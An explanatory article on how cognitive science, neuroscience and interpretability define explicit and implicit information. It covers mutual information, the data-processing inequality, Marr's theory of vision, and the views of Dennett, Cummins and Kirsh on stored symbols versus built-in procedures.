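# Explicit and implicit information: definitions in cognitive science, neuroscience and interpretability

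## Background: information, carriers and readers

In cognitive science, neuroscience and artificial neural network research, information is called *explicit* when a system holds it in a form ready for use, and *implicit* when the system holds it in some other form. The retina is the standard example. When a person looks at a cat, about 100 million light-sensitive cells in the retina respond, and about 1 million output cells, the retinal ganglion cells, send the result to the brain as a pattern of electrical spikes (counts from DiCarlo and Cox, 2007, *Untangling invariant object recognition*). Everything the person can learn by looking, including whether the animal is a cat or a dog, has to pass through that pattern, yet researchers don't say that the retina makes "cat" explicit. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer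 scientists, cites the retina as a classic case of useful information in an unusable format.

Identifying an object from the retina's output is hard because the same object can produce many different patterns of response. Each ganglion cell responds to light in one small part of the visual field, so the pattern a cat produces changes with its position, distance, angle and lighting, and with whether something partly hides it. Almost every encounter produces a new pattern. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, imagine a world without this variation, in which each object always evokes the same retinal response and the retina's output is enough to identify objects easily. In reality, the patterns that cats produce are scattered among those that dogs produce, and no simple rule separates them.

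DiCarlo and Cox illustrate the point with computer-generated images of two faces, each 120 by 120 pixels, under mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting. Each image is a point in a 14,400-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, and all the images of one face form a continuous curved surface. The two surfaces are so tangled that no flat boundary separates them, but they never cross, so each image can still be matched to the correct face. Under severe occlusion, however, two objects can produce the same retinal image. The image then lacks the information needed to tell them apart, and a viewer can do so only by relying on prior assumptions.

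### Carrier, variable, reader, decoder, format

The *carrier* is the physical state that holds the information, such as the firing of retinal ganglion cells, the activations of a network layer or a numeral on paper. The *variable* is what the information is about, such as whether an animal is a cat or a dog. One carrier holds information about many variables at once, and some are easier to extract than others. For example, the position of a bright spot on a dark wall is far easier to extract from the retina than the species of an animal. A claim that some brain area is "explicit" is therefore incomplete unless it names the variable.

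A *reader* is a process inside the system that takes the carrier as input and acts on it. DiCarlo and Cox argue that an animal that can report whether an object is present must have "read-out" neurons somewhere whose firing gives the answer. A *decoder* is a function that an investigator fits to predict the variable from the carrier, using recordings of activity on many occasions and a record of what the animal was seeing on each. A decoder for the activity of an artificial network is usually called a *probe*. A decoder may or may not resemble any reader, but its success shows that the information is present. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, saying that a brain region *represents* the variable adds the claim that the region's activity serves to inform the regions that receive it. That claim needs evidence about effects on those regions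 and on behaviour, because a state can hold information relevant to an animal's goals, in a form that any simple decoder could use, without affecting what the animal does.

*Format* is the layout of a variable in the carrier, which determines the operations a reader needs to extract it. The boundary between format and reading is partly a matter of choice. One can describe object recognition as a very complicated rule applied directly to the retinal pattern, or as a series of transformations followed by a simple rule. DiCarlo and Cox regard the difference as largely one of terminology, but they prefer the second description because it fits the anatomy, in which one visual area feeds the next, and because a single neuron can apply a simple rule in one step.

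Whether a format is usable depends on what is using it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina with an encrypted file, which is as good as the original for anyone who has the key and can apply it. A person's own visual system has, in effect, the key to that person's retina. If a reader is allowed to do enough, the retina does hold "cat" in a usable format, and anyone who wants to deny this must limit what the reader may do.

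### How much information, and what the measure leaves out

The amount of information in a carrier is a separate matter from its format. The usual measure is Claude Shannon's *mutual information*, which Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain as an average reduction in uncertainty. Somebody flips a fair coin out of sight and truthfully reports the result. Before the report the listener had two equally likely possibilities to choose between, and afterwards only one. The report carried one bit, the worth of one well-chosen yes-or-no question. For a carrier C and a variable V, the general formula is

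I(C;V) = Σ p(c,v) · log₂ [ p(c,v) / ( p(c) · p(v) ) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of a carrier state c and a value v of the variable. The top of the fraction is the probability that the two occur together. The bottom is the probability that they would have of occurring together if they had nothing to do with each other. If C and V are in fact unrelated, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and the carrier holds no information about the variable.

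Two coins that are partly dependent share a fraction of a bit. Timme and Lapish describe two coins, each fair by itself, that tend to land alike: both heads with probability 0.4, both tails with probability 0.4, and each mixed result with probability 0.1. Someone who sees one coin can guess the other correctly four times in five. If the coins were unrelated, each combination would have probability 0.25. Dividing the actual probabilities by 0.25 gives 1.6 for the matching results and 0.4 for the mixed ones, which makes the mutual information about 0.28 bits.

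Mutual information is calculated only from probabilities, so the difficulty of extracting the information doesn't affect the result. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* include a proof that mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the carrier's states, meaning one that gives each old state its own new state. Encryption with a fixed key is such a relabelling, and so is any reversible scrambling of a million firing rates. Mutual information thus measures what a reader with unlimited powers could extract. Timme and Lapish consider it a strength that the measure detects relationships of any shape without a prior model of them. They also concede that it reveals little about mechanism. For example, a result of 0.05 bits between two neurons shows that their activities are related, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

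### Why later stages cannot add information

A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* turns this into a real difficulty for anyone who wants to explain what the brain does after the retina. Let V be the variable, C₁ the activity of the retina and C₂ the activity of some later area, and suppose that V affects C₂ only by way of C₁. Then

I(V;C₂) ≤ I(V;C₁)

The proof, as Xie gives it in *Lecture 4*, consists of writing the information that both stages together hold about V in two ways:

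I(V;C₁,C₂) = I(V;C₁) + I(V;C₂|C₁) = I(V;C₂) + I(V;C₁|C₂)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(V;C₂|C₁) is the information about V that the later stage adds for someone who already has the earlier one. This term is zero because everything in C₂ that depends on V came through C₁. The corresponding term on the right, I(V;C₁|C₂), cannot be negative. Therefore I(V;C₁) is at least as large as I(V;C₂), and the two are equal when the earlier stage adds nothing for someone who already has the later one.

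The theorem applies only if all of the brain area's information about the animal comes through the retina. If the animal barks, an area that also receives input from the ears can hold more information about its species than the retina does. The theorem still holds when the viewer has seen cats and dogs before, because learning changes how a later area responds to the retina but adds no information about which animal is there now.

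A later stage can therefore either lose some of the information about a variable or keep the information and change its format. It can do both at once for different variables, and the loss is often harmless. Xie gives the example of tossing a bent coin repeatedly. The total number of heads contains all the information in the full record about how bent the coin is, even though it leaves out the order of the tosses.

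The retina already holds at least as much visual information about the animal as any visual area of the brain, so mutual information alone does not explain what those areas are for. DiCarlo and colleagues accept the theorem that processing cannot add information, and conclude that these areas reformat it, making the identity of objects "more explicit". Baker and colleagues distinguish between all information, which processing can at best preserve, and information in a usable format, which can increase at later stages. This distinction requires a definition of "usable", which definitions of "explicit" have to provide.

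### A code with two units

The same facts hold in an example small enough to check by hand. Two units, *a* and *b*, are each independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. The variable is whether *a* and *b* are equal.

| a | b | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same |
| 0 | 1 | different |
| 1 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 1 | same |

When the pair is the carrier, each of its four states has probability 1/4 and occurs with only one value of the variable, which has probability 1/2. The fraction in the formula is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2) = 2 in every row, and its logarithm is 1. The pair carries exactly 1 bit about the variable, which is the most any carrier could carry.

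On its own, *a* carries 0 bits about whether *a* and *b* match. Each combination of a value of *a* with "same" or "different" has probability 1/4, which is what two unrelated quantities would give (1/2 × 1/2), so every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0. Learning that *a* is 1 still leaves even odds that *b* matches it. The calculation for *b* is identical. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat this arrangement, called the exclusive-or (XOR) gate, as the canonical example of *synergistic* information, which a whole carries but none of its single parts does.

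Suppose next that a later stage keeps *a* but replaces *b* with a new unit *d*, which is 1 when *a* and *b* differ and 0 when they match. This re-description is one-to-one, since *a* and *d* together determine *b*, so the new pair carries the same 1 bit about the variable as the old pair did. The reformatting makes the variable easier to extract, because *d* now carries the whole bit by itself. But it makes the value of *b* harder to extract, because reading it once took a single unit and now takes both *a* and *d*, neither of which carries any information about it alone.

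A stage that passed on only *d* would lose half the information in the original pair but keep all the information about "same or different". That information would be lost if the stage passed on only *a*, and by the data-processing inequality, nothing downstream that depended on *a* alone could recover it.

The two-unit code has no noise and no missing data, so when a definition classes "same or different" as implicit in *a* and *b*, the reason must be the format or the reader. The following sections apply each definition of "explicit" to the code.

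### Three uses of the word and four definitions

Scientists and laypeople use "explicit" for at least three properties, often without saying which they mean. One is a property of format. In this sense, "same or different" is explicit in *d* and implicit in *a* and *b*, regardless of the rest of the system. Neuroscientists often use the word this way for information that one more stage of plausible neural processing could extract.

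Another property is whether a reader within the system can access the information. A clerk cannot use a clearly written ledger that is locked in an office he cannot enter. Baker and colleagues point out that if activity in one brain area cannot influence a second area, the second area cannot use the information, however conveniently it is laid out. Access depends on the connections between carrier and reader, so a carrier that is accessible to one reader may not be accessible to others.

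In a third sense, information is implicit when a person cannot put it into words. Native English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" wrong, but most could not state the rule for ordering adjectives. Their knowledge of the rule is implicit even though it clearly affects their speech, so a person's inability to report information does not show that their brain lacks access to it.

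Four technical definitions each make one of these uses more precise. The vision scientist David Marr calls information explicit when a representation brings it to the foreground rather than leaving it in the background. For the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, information is explicit when it is available to a system without further computation. Developmental and cognitive psychologists connect explicitness with a person's ability to recombine information for new purposes or report it in words. Many neuroscientists call a variable explicit in a population of neurons when a linear decoder can predict it from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity.

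## What Marr meant by making information explicit

In *Vision*, David Marr (1982) defines a representation as "a formal system for making explicit certain entities or types of information", together with a statement of how the system does this. By a formal system he means just a set of symbols with rules for combining them, so the alphabet and musical notation both qualify. He calls the result of applying a representation to a particular thing a *description* of that thing.

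His main example is the number thirty-seven. In Arabic notation, one breaks it into powers of ten, (3 × 10) + (7 × 1), and writes the multipliers with the largest power on the left, which gives 37. Binary notation does the same with powers of two. Thirty-seven is 32 + 4 + 1, with no sixteen, eight or two, so its binary description is 100101. The Roman description, XXXVII, consists of three tens, a five and two ones.

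| Number | Arabic | Binary | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirty-seven | 37 | 100101 | XXXVII |
| sixty-four | 64 | 1000000 | LXIV |
| one hundred | 100 | 1100100 | C |

The three notations carry the same information, since anyone who knows the rules can convert each into the others, but they make different properties of a number easy to see. In Arabic notation, a power of ten is a 1 followed only by zeros, so 100 is obviously one, but recognizing 64 as a power of two takes some work. In binary, 1000000 (64) is obviously a power of two, but 1100100 (100) is not obviously a power of ten. Marr concludes that every representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which is pushed into the background and "may be quite hard to recover".

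The choice of notation also affects what people can easily do with a number. Putting a zero on the end of 37 multiplies it by ten, and putting a zero on the end of binary 100101 doubles it. Long multiplication works in both notations because each column stands for a power of the base. Roman numerals have no such columns, and Marr considers arithmetic with them difficult, especially multiplication. Computer engineers faced a similar choice. Electronic circuits suit binary, but people supply figures and want answers in decimal. When Marr was writing, general-purpose computers mostly converted the figures to binary and back again, while pocket calculators mostly used less efficient circuits that worked in decimal throughout.

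### From light intensities to edges

Marr treats vision as a series of representations, each of which makes explicit something that the previous one left implicit. The first is the image, an array of light intensities at points on the retina. These intensities are explicit but of little direct use, because each depends jointly on the shape of the surfaces in view, how much light they reflect, the illumination and the viewer's position. A dark patch may be a shadow, dark paint or a surface that faces away from the light.

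The next representation, the *primal sketch*, makes explicit where intensity changes and how those places are arranged. A process first blurs the image to remove detail finer than a chosen scale. It then computes the second derivative of the intensity, which passes through zero where the intensity changes most steeply. Marr suggests a simple neural circuit for detecting these *zero-crossings*. One cell fires when the value on one side is positive, another fires when the value on the other side is negative, and a gate responds only if both are firing. The process runs with several amounts of blur because a soft shadow and a fine scratch show up at different scales.

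If zero-crossings at neighbouring scales agree in position and orientation, Marr assumes that they have a single physical cause, and the process combines them into one symbol. The result is a list of edges, bars, blobs and line endings, with measurements for each. Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth processed one photograph this way by computer. One entry in its list is a blob at position (146, 21) with an orientation of 105, a contrast of 76, a length of 16 and a width of 6.

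Marr thought that the step from intensities to zero-crossings probably loses no information. He relied on B. F. Logan's 1977 theorem that certain one-dimensional signals can be reconstructed from their zero-crossings alone, apart from their overall size. He admitted that the theorem does not strictly cover two-dimensional images or the filters he used. If he was right, the step changes only the format of the information, which the data-processing inequality allows.

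A list of edges and blobs leaves much implicit. The positions of five marks determine whether they lie in a line, but no symbol in the list stands for the line. Marr compares this to how XXXVII leaves the binary form of thirty-seven implicit. Further processes therefore group similar marks into larger ones and connect neighbouring marks with "virtual lines", which record the distance and direction between them. They also insert boundaries where the density, size or orientation of the marks changes abruptly. Such changes often occur where a surface bends or ends, so the finished sketch helps later processes work out the layout of surfaces.

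A portrait of Abraham Lincoln made of coarse grey squares illustrates how the visual system can register information without making it explicit. At coarse scales, the zero-crossings follow Lincoln's face, yet people normally see only squares. They can't make the face appear by trying to see it, but they can by squinting or letting the picture go out of focus. According to Marr, the edges of the squares account for the coarse zero-crossings too, so the combining process creates no separate symbols for the face. When Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the intermediate scales from the picture in 1973, people saw Lincoln behind a visible grid. Marr's theory predicts this, because the coarse and fine zero-crossings no longer match. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as interference between neighbouring scales.

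### Surfaces in view

Some animals don't seem to represent surfaces explicitly. A housefly lands when the pattern of light on its eyes expands fast enough, and it chases other flies using little more than the direction of a small moving patch and how fast that direction changes. Marr thinks it very unlikely that the fly represents a surface as such, even though its behaviour depends on information about surfaces.

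Marr argues that human vision builds a *2½-D sketch*, which makes explicit the orientation of each visible patch of surface, its rough distance from the viewer, and the lines where either changes abruptly. He pictures the orientations as a field of needles, whose lengths show how steeply the surface slants and whose directions show which way it slopes. Several processes supply the sketch from zero-crossings and the primal sketch. One compares the images in the two eyes, and others use motion, texture, shading or the outlines of objects. The sketch gives the visual system a common format for combining their results and resolving conflicts between them.

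At the time, many computer scientists were trying to divide images directly into objects. In one of Marr's examples, a photograph of two overlapping leaves, the intensity hardly changes along part of the boundary between them. A program that relies only on differences in intensity cannot recover the whole edge, though people see it easily. Other programs filled such gaps with specific knowledge, for example that a black blob at desk height is probably a telephone. Marr instead proposed describing the surfaces before deciding which objects they belong to.

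He also asked whether the sketch holds both distance and orientation or holds only one and computes the other when needed. A process can work out orientation from distance by comparing neighbouring points. It can also recover relative distance from orientation by adding up the slopes, as long as it stops wherever the surface breaks. Marr looked for evidence in how well people judge each. They judge orientation to within a degree or two, but are much worse at comparing the distances of surfaces in different parts of the visual field. This counts against the idea that the brain stores distance accurately and derives orientation from it.

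However, people can take in only a limited range of depths at once, about two degrees of *disparity* (the difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images). Marr could not see why this limit would exist if the brain stored only orientations, so he concluded that it probably represents orientation accurately and distance roughly. Behaviour can help to distinguish a stored quantity from a derived one in this way, but the evidence is not decisive, because poor comparisons of distance might also result from errors in the comparison process. Marr acknowledged that psychologists had not yet tested the 2½-D sketch in any determined way.

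### Shapes for recognition

The 2½-D sketch changes whenever the viewer moves, which makes it poorly suited to recognising objects. The last representation in the series, the *3-D model*, describes an object's shape in coordinates fixed to the object. The visual system first finds the object's natural axes, such as its longest dimension or a line of symmetry, and then describes the parts relative to them. The model of a person has one axis for the whole body and six component axes for the torso, head and limbs. The arm has its own model, which divides it into an upper arm and a forearm, and further models describe smaller parts, down to the fingers. To recognise someone, the visual system compares such a description with models stored in memory.

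The neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington studied patients with damage to the left parietal lobe. Many could not name an object or say what it was for, but could show that they had perceived its shape, even from an unusual angle. Her work suggested to Marr that vision can produce a description of an object's shape without knowledge of its use.

Marr and Nishihara (1977), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, had already proposed criteria for judging any representation of shape. *Accessibility* means that a process can compute the description from an image using a reasonable amount of time and memory. *Scope* is the range of shapes that the representation can describe, and *uniqueness* means that the same shape always receives the same description. *Stability* means that similar shapes receive similar descriptions, and *sensitivity* means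 that the descriptions still reflect small differences between shapes.

These requirements conflict. Suppose a representation describes shapes as stacks of tiny cubes. It has a wide scope, but it fails the test of uniqueness because shifting the grid by half a cube can change the whole description. Cubes a foot wide largely solve that problem, but a stack of six, which might represent a person, would leave out the arms. A stick figure does better because its sticks follow the body's own axes. A single stick gives a very stable description of the whole body, and smaller sticks can add the limbs and fingers.

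Marr and Nishihara distinguish information that a representation makes explicit, information that remains available but is not directly obtainable, and information that the representation discards. The size of the representation's basic elements, or *primitives*, determines which of these happens to a piece of information. A stick figure with one stick for each limb makes the arm explicit and discards the fingers. In a description made of thousands of small surface patches, the arm is still available, but a later process has to work out which patches belong to it. Background information, in Marr's sense, is information that a later process can still recover.

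Larger primitives cannot solve the problem of recognition by themselves. Marr and Nishihara consider the extreme case in which a single primitive describes an entire shape, for example with one symbol for "cat" and another for "dog". This works only if earlier processes reliably choose the right symbol, which means they have already recognised the animal. Marr makes a related point about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding such a cell would show that the brain makes her presence explicit, but not how or why it does so.

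The 3-D model stage of Marr's theory has met particular resistance. Shimon Ullman, a former student and colleague of Marr's, writes in his foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision* that later experiments and computational work challenged the model's central role. Computer vision turned to methods that describe the different ways an object can appear. Ullman thinks human vision probably uses both kinds of description. Both sides of the dispute can accept Marr's definition of "explicit" while disagreeing about which information the visual system makes explicit.

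### The missing process

The definition alone often doesn't settle whether a piece of information is explicit. With Roman numerals, the answer depends on the procedure used to work with them. Marr says that they make addition hard, which is true for someone who adds in columns. But a person can also add XXXVII and XV by pooling the letters to get XXXXVVII, exchanging the two Vs for an X, and exchanging the resulting five Xs for an L. This gives LII and takes no more skill than changing coins.

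Marr also offers no measure of *how* explicit something is. In binary, the final 1 in 100101 shows that thirty-seven is odd. In Arabic notation, one also has to know that 7 is odd. To find out whether 37 is divisible by three, one can add its digits and check whether the total is. Each fact is harder to extract than the last, but Marr's definition doesn't specify where they stop being explicit. Marr and Nishihara acknowledge the problem by describing some information as "available but not directly obtainable", but they don't set a boundary.

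Another difficulty is that Marr's definition was made for symbols. In *Visual Information Processing*, Marr describes vision as the construction of "efficient symbolic descriptions" from images. A numeral consists of separate digits with agreed meanings, whereas a population of neurons has graded activity and no agreed alphabet. Marr does extend the idea somewhat beyond written symbols. He counts an array of light intensities as a representation, and his circuit for zero-crossings shows how a cell could act as the symbol for an edge. But the definition gives no rule for deciding whether a pattern across thousands of neurons counts as a symbol for a variable when no single neuron carries much information about that variable.

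Marr could reply that he never meant anyone to study representations apart from the processes that use them. He explains a cash register at three levels: what it computes and why, the representation and procedure it uses, and the machinery that carries the procedure out. The representation and procedure belong to the same level because the choice of one often depends on the other. Once an investigator knows that the register adds digits from right to left and carries when a column exceeds nine, they can count the steps and give "easy" and "hard" a definite meaning. The same approach can work for a brain area. If an investigator can identify the neurons that receive the area's activity and the operations they can perform, the patterns those neurons can distinguish will serve as the area's symbols.

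This reply answers the objections, but it requires more than the definition provides. The definition includes a statement of how the system makes things explicit, but in Marr's examples this is a rule for *writing* a description, such as the rule for turning a number into digits. Investigators have to discover separately how something reads the description. The reply also makes explicitness depend on the reader, as usability does. In addition, the symbols don't contain everything a process relies on. For example, the process that recovers shape from motion works only because most objects are rigid, and no symbol represents that fact.

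### Marr's definition and the two-unit code

In the two-unit code, *a* and *b* can each serve as a symbol, so their values are explicit. No symbol stands for "same" or "different", so that variable is in the background by Marr's definition. In Marr and Nishihara's terms, it is available but not directly obtainable.

To make explicit whether *a* and *b* differ, a process compares them and records the answer in the new unit *d*. Two gates like the one in Marr's zero-crossing circuit can detect the difference. One responds when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the other responds when *b* is 1 and *a* is 0, and *d* is 1 if either responds. The virtual lines in the primal sketch record a richer comparison, since a process draws one between neighbouring marks only if they are similar enough. But a reader that can compare two units in a single step can use the original pair just as well as *d*, and the code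 alone doesn't show whether the reader can do this.

Replacing *b* with *d* is an example of Marr's trade-off, but a code that keeps all three units avoids it. The value of *b* and the answer to "same or different" are then both explicit, but the code needs an extra unit that adds no information. The trade-off is therefore unavoidable only when the number of units is fixed.

Adding symbols soon becomes impractical, however. The state of *a* and *b* can answer seven yes-or-no questions, counting a question and its opposite as one: the value of each unit, whether they match, and whether the pair is in each of its four possible states. Seven units could make all the answers explicit. With three original units there are 127 such questions, and with five there are more than two billion. If every answer needs its own unit, a carrier of realistic size can make only a tiny fraction of them explicit,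 and which ones are useful depends on what the system has to do.

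## Stored symbols, built-in procedures and the cost of extraction

No carrier has a symbol for everything that follows from it, so a system must rely heavily on information that has no symbol of its own. Philosophers disagree about whether such information can be explicit. On the *structural view*, information is explicit only if a separate state stands for it. On the *process view*, it is explicit if the system can use it immediately, whatever state holds it. The labels come from *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990), which defends a version of the process view.

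The best-known defenders of the structural view are Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who hold that thinking is computation on symbols in the brain. As Steiner (2005) explains in *Mental Explicitness*, they call information explicit when a distinct physical unit encodes it by its *syntax*, the symbol's form rather than what it is about. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain. On Fodor's view, some state of her brain stands for "it will rain", and the form of that state determines how it affects her other states and eventually moves her arm. Fodor requires such a symbol for every thought that causes someone to act, but not for beliefs that a person holds but isn't using.

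### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In the early 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three styles in which a system can hold information. His definition of *explicit*, which Steiner quotes, requires a physically structured object, such as a formula, in "the functionally relevant place in the system". The object must belong to a set of elements that have an interpretation, and the system must have some mechanism for reading it. By this definition, the ledger in the locked office is not explicit because it is in the wrong place, nor is a recipe in Finnish explicit for a cook who reads only English. Marr's definition lacked the requirement for a reading mechanism.

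*Implicit* information, in Dennett's sense, is whatever follows logically from the explicit information. A system that stores Euclid's axioms implicitly holds every theorem of his geometry, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. Like mutual information, logical implication doesn't depend on how hard the answer is to extract. A system with limited time and memory can derive only some of what its formulas imply. It may also produce answers that its formulas don't imply, for example when a database sends a sum to the computer's arithmetic circuits.

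Those circuits hold *tacit* information, which is built into how a process works. A pocket calculator displays 13 when someone enters 6 + 7, but it need not contain a formula that states the rules of addition, because its wiring produces the right result. Someone who searched the calculator's memory would not find the rules and could not derive them from any numbers stored there.

### The queen that comes out early

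Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that program's queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what sort of information the designer was describing.

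Cummins first sets aside a case he finds boring, in which a running program creates an explicit goal that the programmer never wrote. A program might contain a general rule for adopting the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances regularly arise early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the program will create the goal "deploy the queen" as it runs. Because this goal is an ordinary explicit symbol, finding out what a system represents requires examining its states while it runs as well as the text of the program. Cummins then supposes that no such symbol ever appears, and describes several ways the system could still contain the information.

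Information may be implicit in the order of a program's steps. Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. By the time it checks the capacitors, the power supply must be working, so the program doesn't need to store that fact. Cummins calls such information *control-implicit*. In the chess program, the designer might try to protect the queen by having the program consider the lowest-rated pieces first and move on to a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move. But suppose the routine that scores moves heavily favors aggression, which suits the middle and end of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the moves of the lower-rated pieces and turns to the queen much too soon.

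In other cases part of the information lies in the surroundings. Cummins imagines giving someone directions to his house using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. Anyone who follows them from the right starting point will arrive, so they fix where he lives. But they don't state the location, and nobody can deduce it without following them, either on the ground or on a detailed map. Someone who also had directions to Paul's house could not tell, without following either set, whether Paul and Cummins live in the same place. Cummins calls this information *domain-implicit*. Similarly, a chess program might bring out its queen early because its tactics for controlling the centre are so weak that good opponents can regularly threaten its knights, and only a queen move can defend them. The program's own rules need not mention early queen moves, and Cummins remarks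 that getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

A program may also contain the designer's intended rule, "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen." According to Cummins, even this program does not believe it should deploy its queen early. It *executes* the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it records them and consults those records when it chooses a move. For Cummins, a system believes or knows something only if it contains a representation of it, the representation is available as a premise in reasoning, and it can be checked against evidence, and the queen rule meets none of these conditions.

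One objection is that an ordinary computer stores the program's text in memory, so it does contain a symbol for the queen rule. Cummins replies that a different system reads that text: the interpreter, the software that carries out programs. If an engineer built the same program directly into circuits, the machine would play the same chess without any text. His reply is convincing, but it also shows that the structural view depends on a reader, since a formula inside a machine may be explicit for one process and play no part as a symbol in another.

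The designer's remark predicts early queen moves equally well in all these cases, but the programs would respond differently to changes. New weights in the scoring routine would stop the early queen moves in the program that runs out of aggressive moves. Against a timid opponent, the program with the weak tactics would have no reason to move its queen, while the program with the queen rule would still bring it out. An investigator who finds no symbol for a piece of information can therefore discover where it comes from by changing the parts of the system and its surroundings one at a time.

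Cummins also uses the distinction to question a common account of expertise. A novice who wants to repair an appliance may know that it won't start if it is unplugged, and work out from this that he should check the plug. An expert goes straight to the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins thinks the two people know different things, since the expert knows what to do and the novice has to work it out, whereas many researchers at the time described this as one piece of knowledge in two formats. If the rule also becomes part of how the expert operates and she can no longer consult it, Cummins no longer counts it as knowledge, although it still guides what she does.

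### Does the visual system know that objects are rigid?

Marr's theory of vision contains a similar case. As an object turns, the points in its image move relative to one another, and many combinations of shape and deformation could produce the same movement. The process that recovers shape from motion gets a definite answer by treating the object as rigid. Psychologists often say that the visual system assumes or knows that objects are rigid, although no symbol in it represents that fact.

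Kirsh asks whether rigidity might be only a condition under which the process succeeds. The process correctly computes the shape of a rigid object, but when an object bends, the process may never settle on an answer, or the viewer may see an illusion. One can describe all this without attributing any knowledge to the visual system. But natural selection presumably favoured procedures that suit a world of mostly rigid things. Noam Chomsky holds that inborn constraints, which he calls universal grammar, are causes of what children learn when they learn a language. Kirsh sees no clear reason to treat the rigidity assumption differently.

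Part of the disagreement disappears once one specifies which variable the information is about. The procedure is the same whether or not the particular object in view is rigid, so the procedure itself carries no information about that object's rigidity, although its failure to reach an answer might. Whether objects are *generally* rigid varies only across possible environments. Animals that evolved among jellyfish might well have a different procedure, and in that sense the human one does carry information about the world that shaped it. This information is tacit, and calling it knowledge would be misleading, because the viewer cannot use it as a premise and seeing a jellyfish does not lead the visual system to revise it.

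### Why some rules cannot be symbols

The structural view cannot avoid tacit information altogether, because no system can store every rule it follows. Suppose a robot stores the sentences "It is raining" and "If it is raining, take an umbrella". To act on them, it has to combine them. If that requires another stored sentence, such as "Carry out any instruction whose condition holds", then the robot needs a further sentence to apply that one, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made the point in 1895 with a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles to write down, as an extra premise, that the conclusion follows from them. Each time he does so, the tortoise asks for another, and he never reaches the conclusion.

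Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this argument. As Steiner notes, they require symbols for what a computation operates on, but allow its rules to be "hardwired", or built into the machinery. Cummins makes the same point about programming. Storing a rule in memory isn't enough to get it executed, because something still has to pass control to it.

The regress shows only that a system must execute at least one rule that it does not store. It leaves open which rule and how many. A computer, for example, can run on a small fixed set of built-in operations while its memory holds millions of instructions. The argument therefore can't settle whether the rules of English grammar are stored as symbols in the brain, which one has to investigate the brain to find out. But it does rule out any definition on which stored symbols alone make information usable, because the system must already have some ability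 to read them that does not itself come from reading symbols.

### Kirsh's argument from the printed word

The process view starts from what a reader can do. According to Kirsh, people's intuitions about explicitness come from printed words. As Steiner sets them out, a printed word has four relevant properties:

- it is visible and has a definite location
- it can move to another context and keep its meaning
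- it has a definite meaning
- its meaning is directly available to anyone who understands the language, without translation or interpretation.

A word on a page has all four properties, but other things have only some of them. A word in a word-search puzzle has a location and a definite meaning, and somebody could copy it onto another page, but a person may need several minutes to find it. It is therefore explicit by the first three properties but not by the last. The opposite is true of an artificial neural network trained to recognise cats. Information about what cats look like is stored in the strengths of a very large number of connections, which also store information about dogs and chairs. No separate piece of the network stands for "cats have pointed ears", but the network uses that information as soon as it receives a picture. Anyone who treats all four properties as marks of explicitness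 will give contradictory answers about such cases, and Kirsh concludes that the ordinary intuitions are inconsistent.

His solution is to put availability first. In a passage that Steiner quotes, he defines explicitness by how fast a system can get at information and use it. He then rewrites the other properties in the same terms. He replaces definite location with the requirement that a reader can easily separate one symbol from another. He replaces movability and definite meaning with the requirement that the symbol is trivial to identify, fits within the reader's span of attention, and can be read in *constant time*. The information that the symbol makes explicit depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

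The term comes from computer science, where a process takes constant time if the number of steps it needs has an upper limit that doesn't rise with the size of the input. Reading the first name on a guest list takes one step whether the list has ten names or ten thousand. Finding out whether Smith is on an unsorted list can mean checking every name, so doubling the list can double the number of checks. If the list is alphabetical, one can check the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain Smith, and repeat. This takes at most 14 checks for ten thousand names, but it still isn't constant time, because twenty thousand names may take 15.

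Kirsh's criterion draws the boundary between explicit and implicit information that Marr's definition lacked, and Marr's numerals illustrate it. The last digit shows whether a number is odd, however long the number is, but testing for divisibility by three needs every digit. By this criterion, the numeral makes the number's parity explicit and leaves its divisibility by three implicit, at least for a reader that goes straight to the last digit and otherwise reads one digit at a time.

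### The fifth root of 3125

Kirsh later replaced the boundary between explicit and implicit information with a scale. The less computation a creature needs to extract a piece of information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes it for that creature. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" both refer to the number five, but most people have to calculate to get from the phrase to the number. They might raise each whole number to the fifth power in turn, getting 1, 32, 243, 1,024 and finally 3,125. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" also refers to five, but Kirsh regards it as even less explicit because the multiplications are longer.

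This ranking holds only for some readers. The two phrases are about equally explicit to a reader who has memorised the powers of five up to the seventeenth and can look up both answers. They are also about equally explicit to a reader who knows that the roots are whole numbers, because she can find both in about as many steps, without long multiplication. Both powers end in 5, so their roots must also end in 5. Ten to the fifth is 100,000 and ten to the seventeenth has eighteen digits, so both roots are smaller than ten and must be 5. The cost of extraction therefore depends on the reader's methods as well as on its memory.

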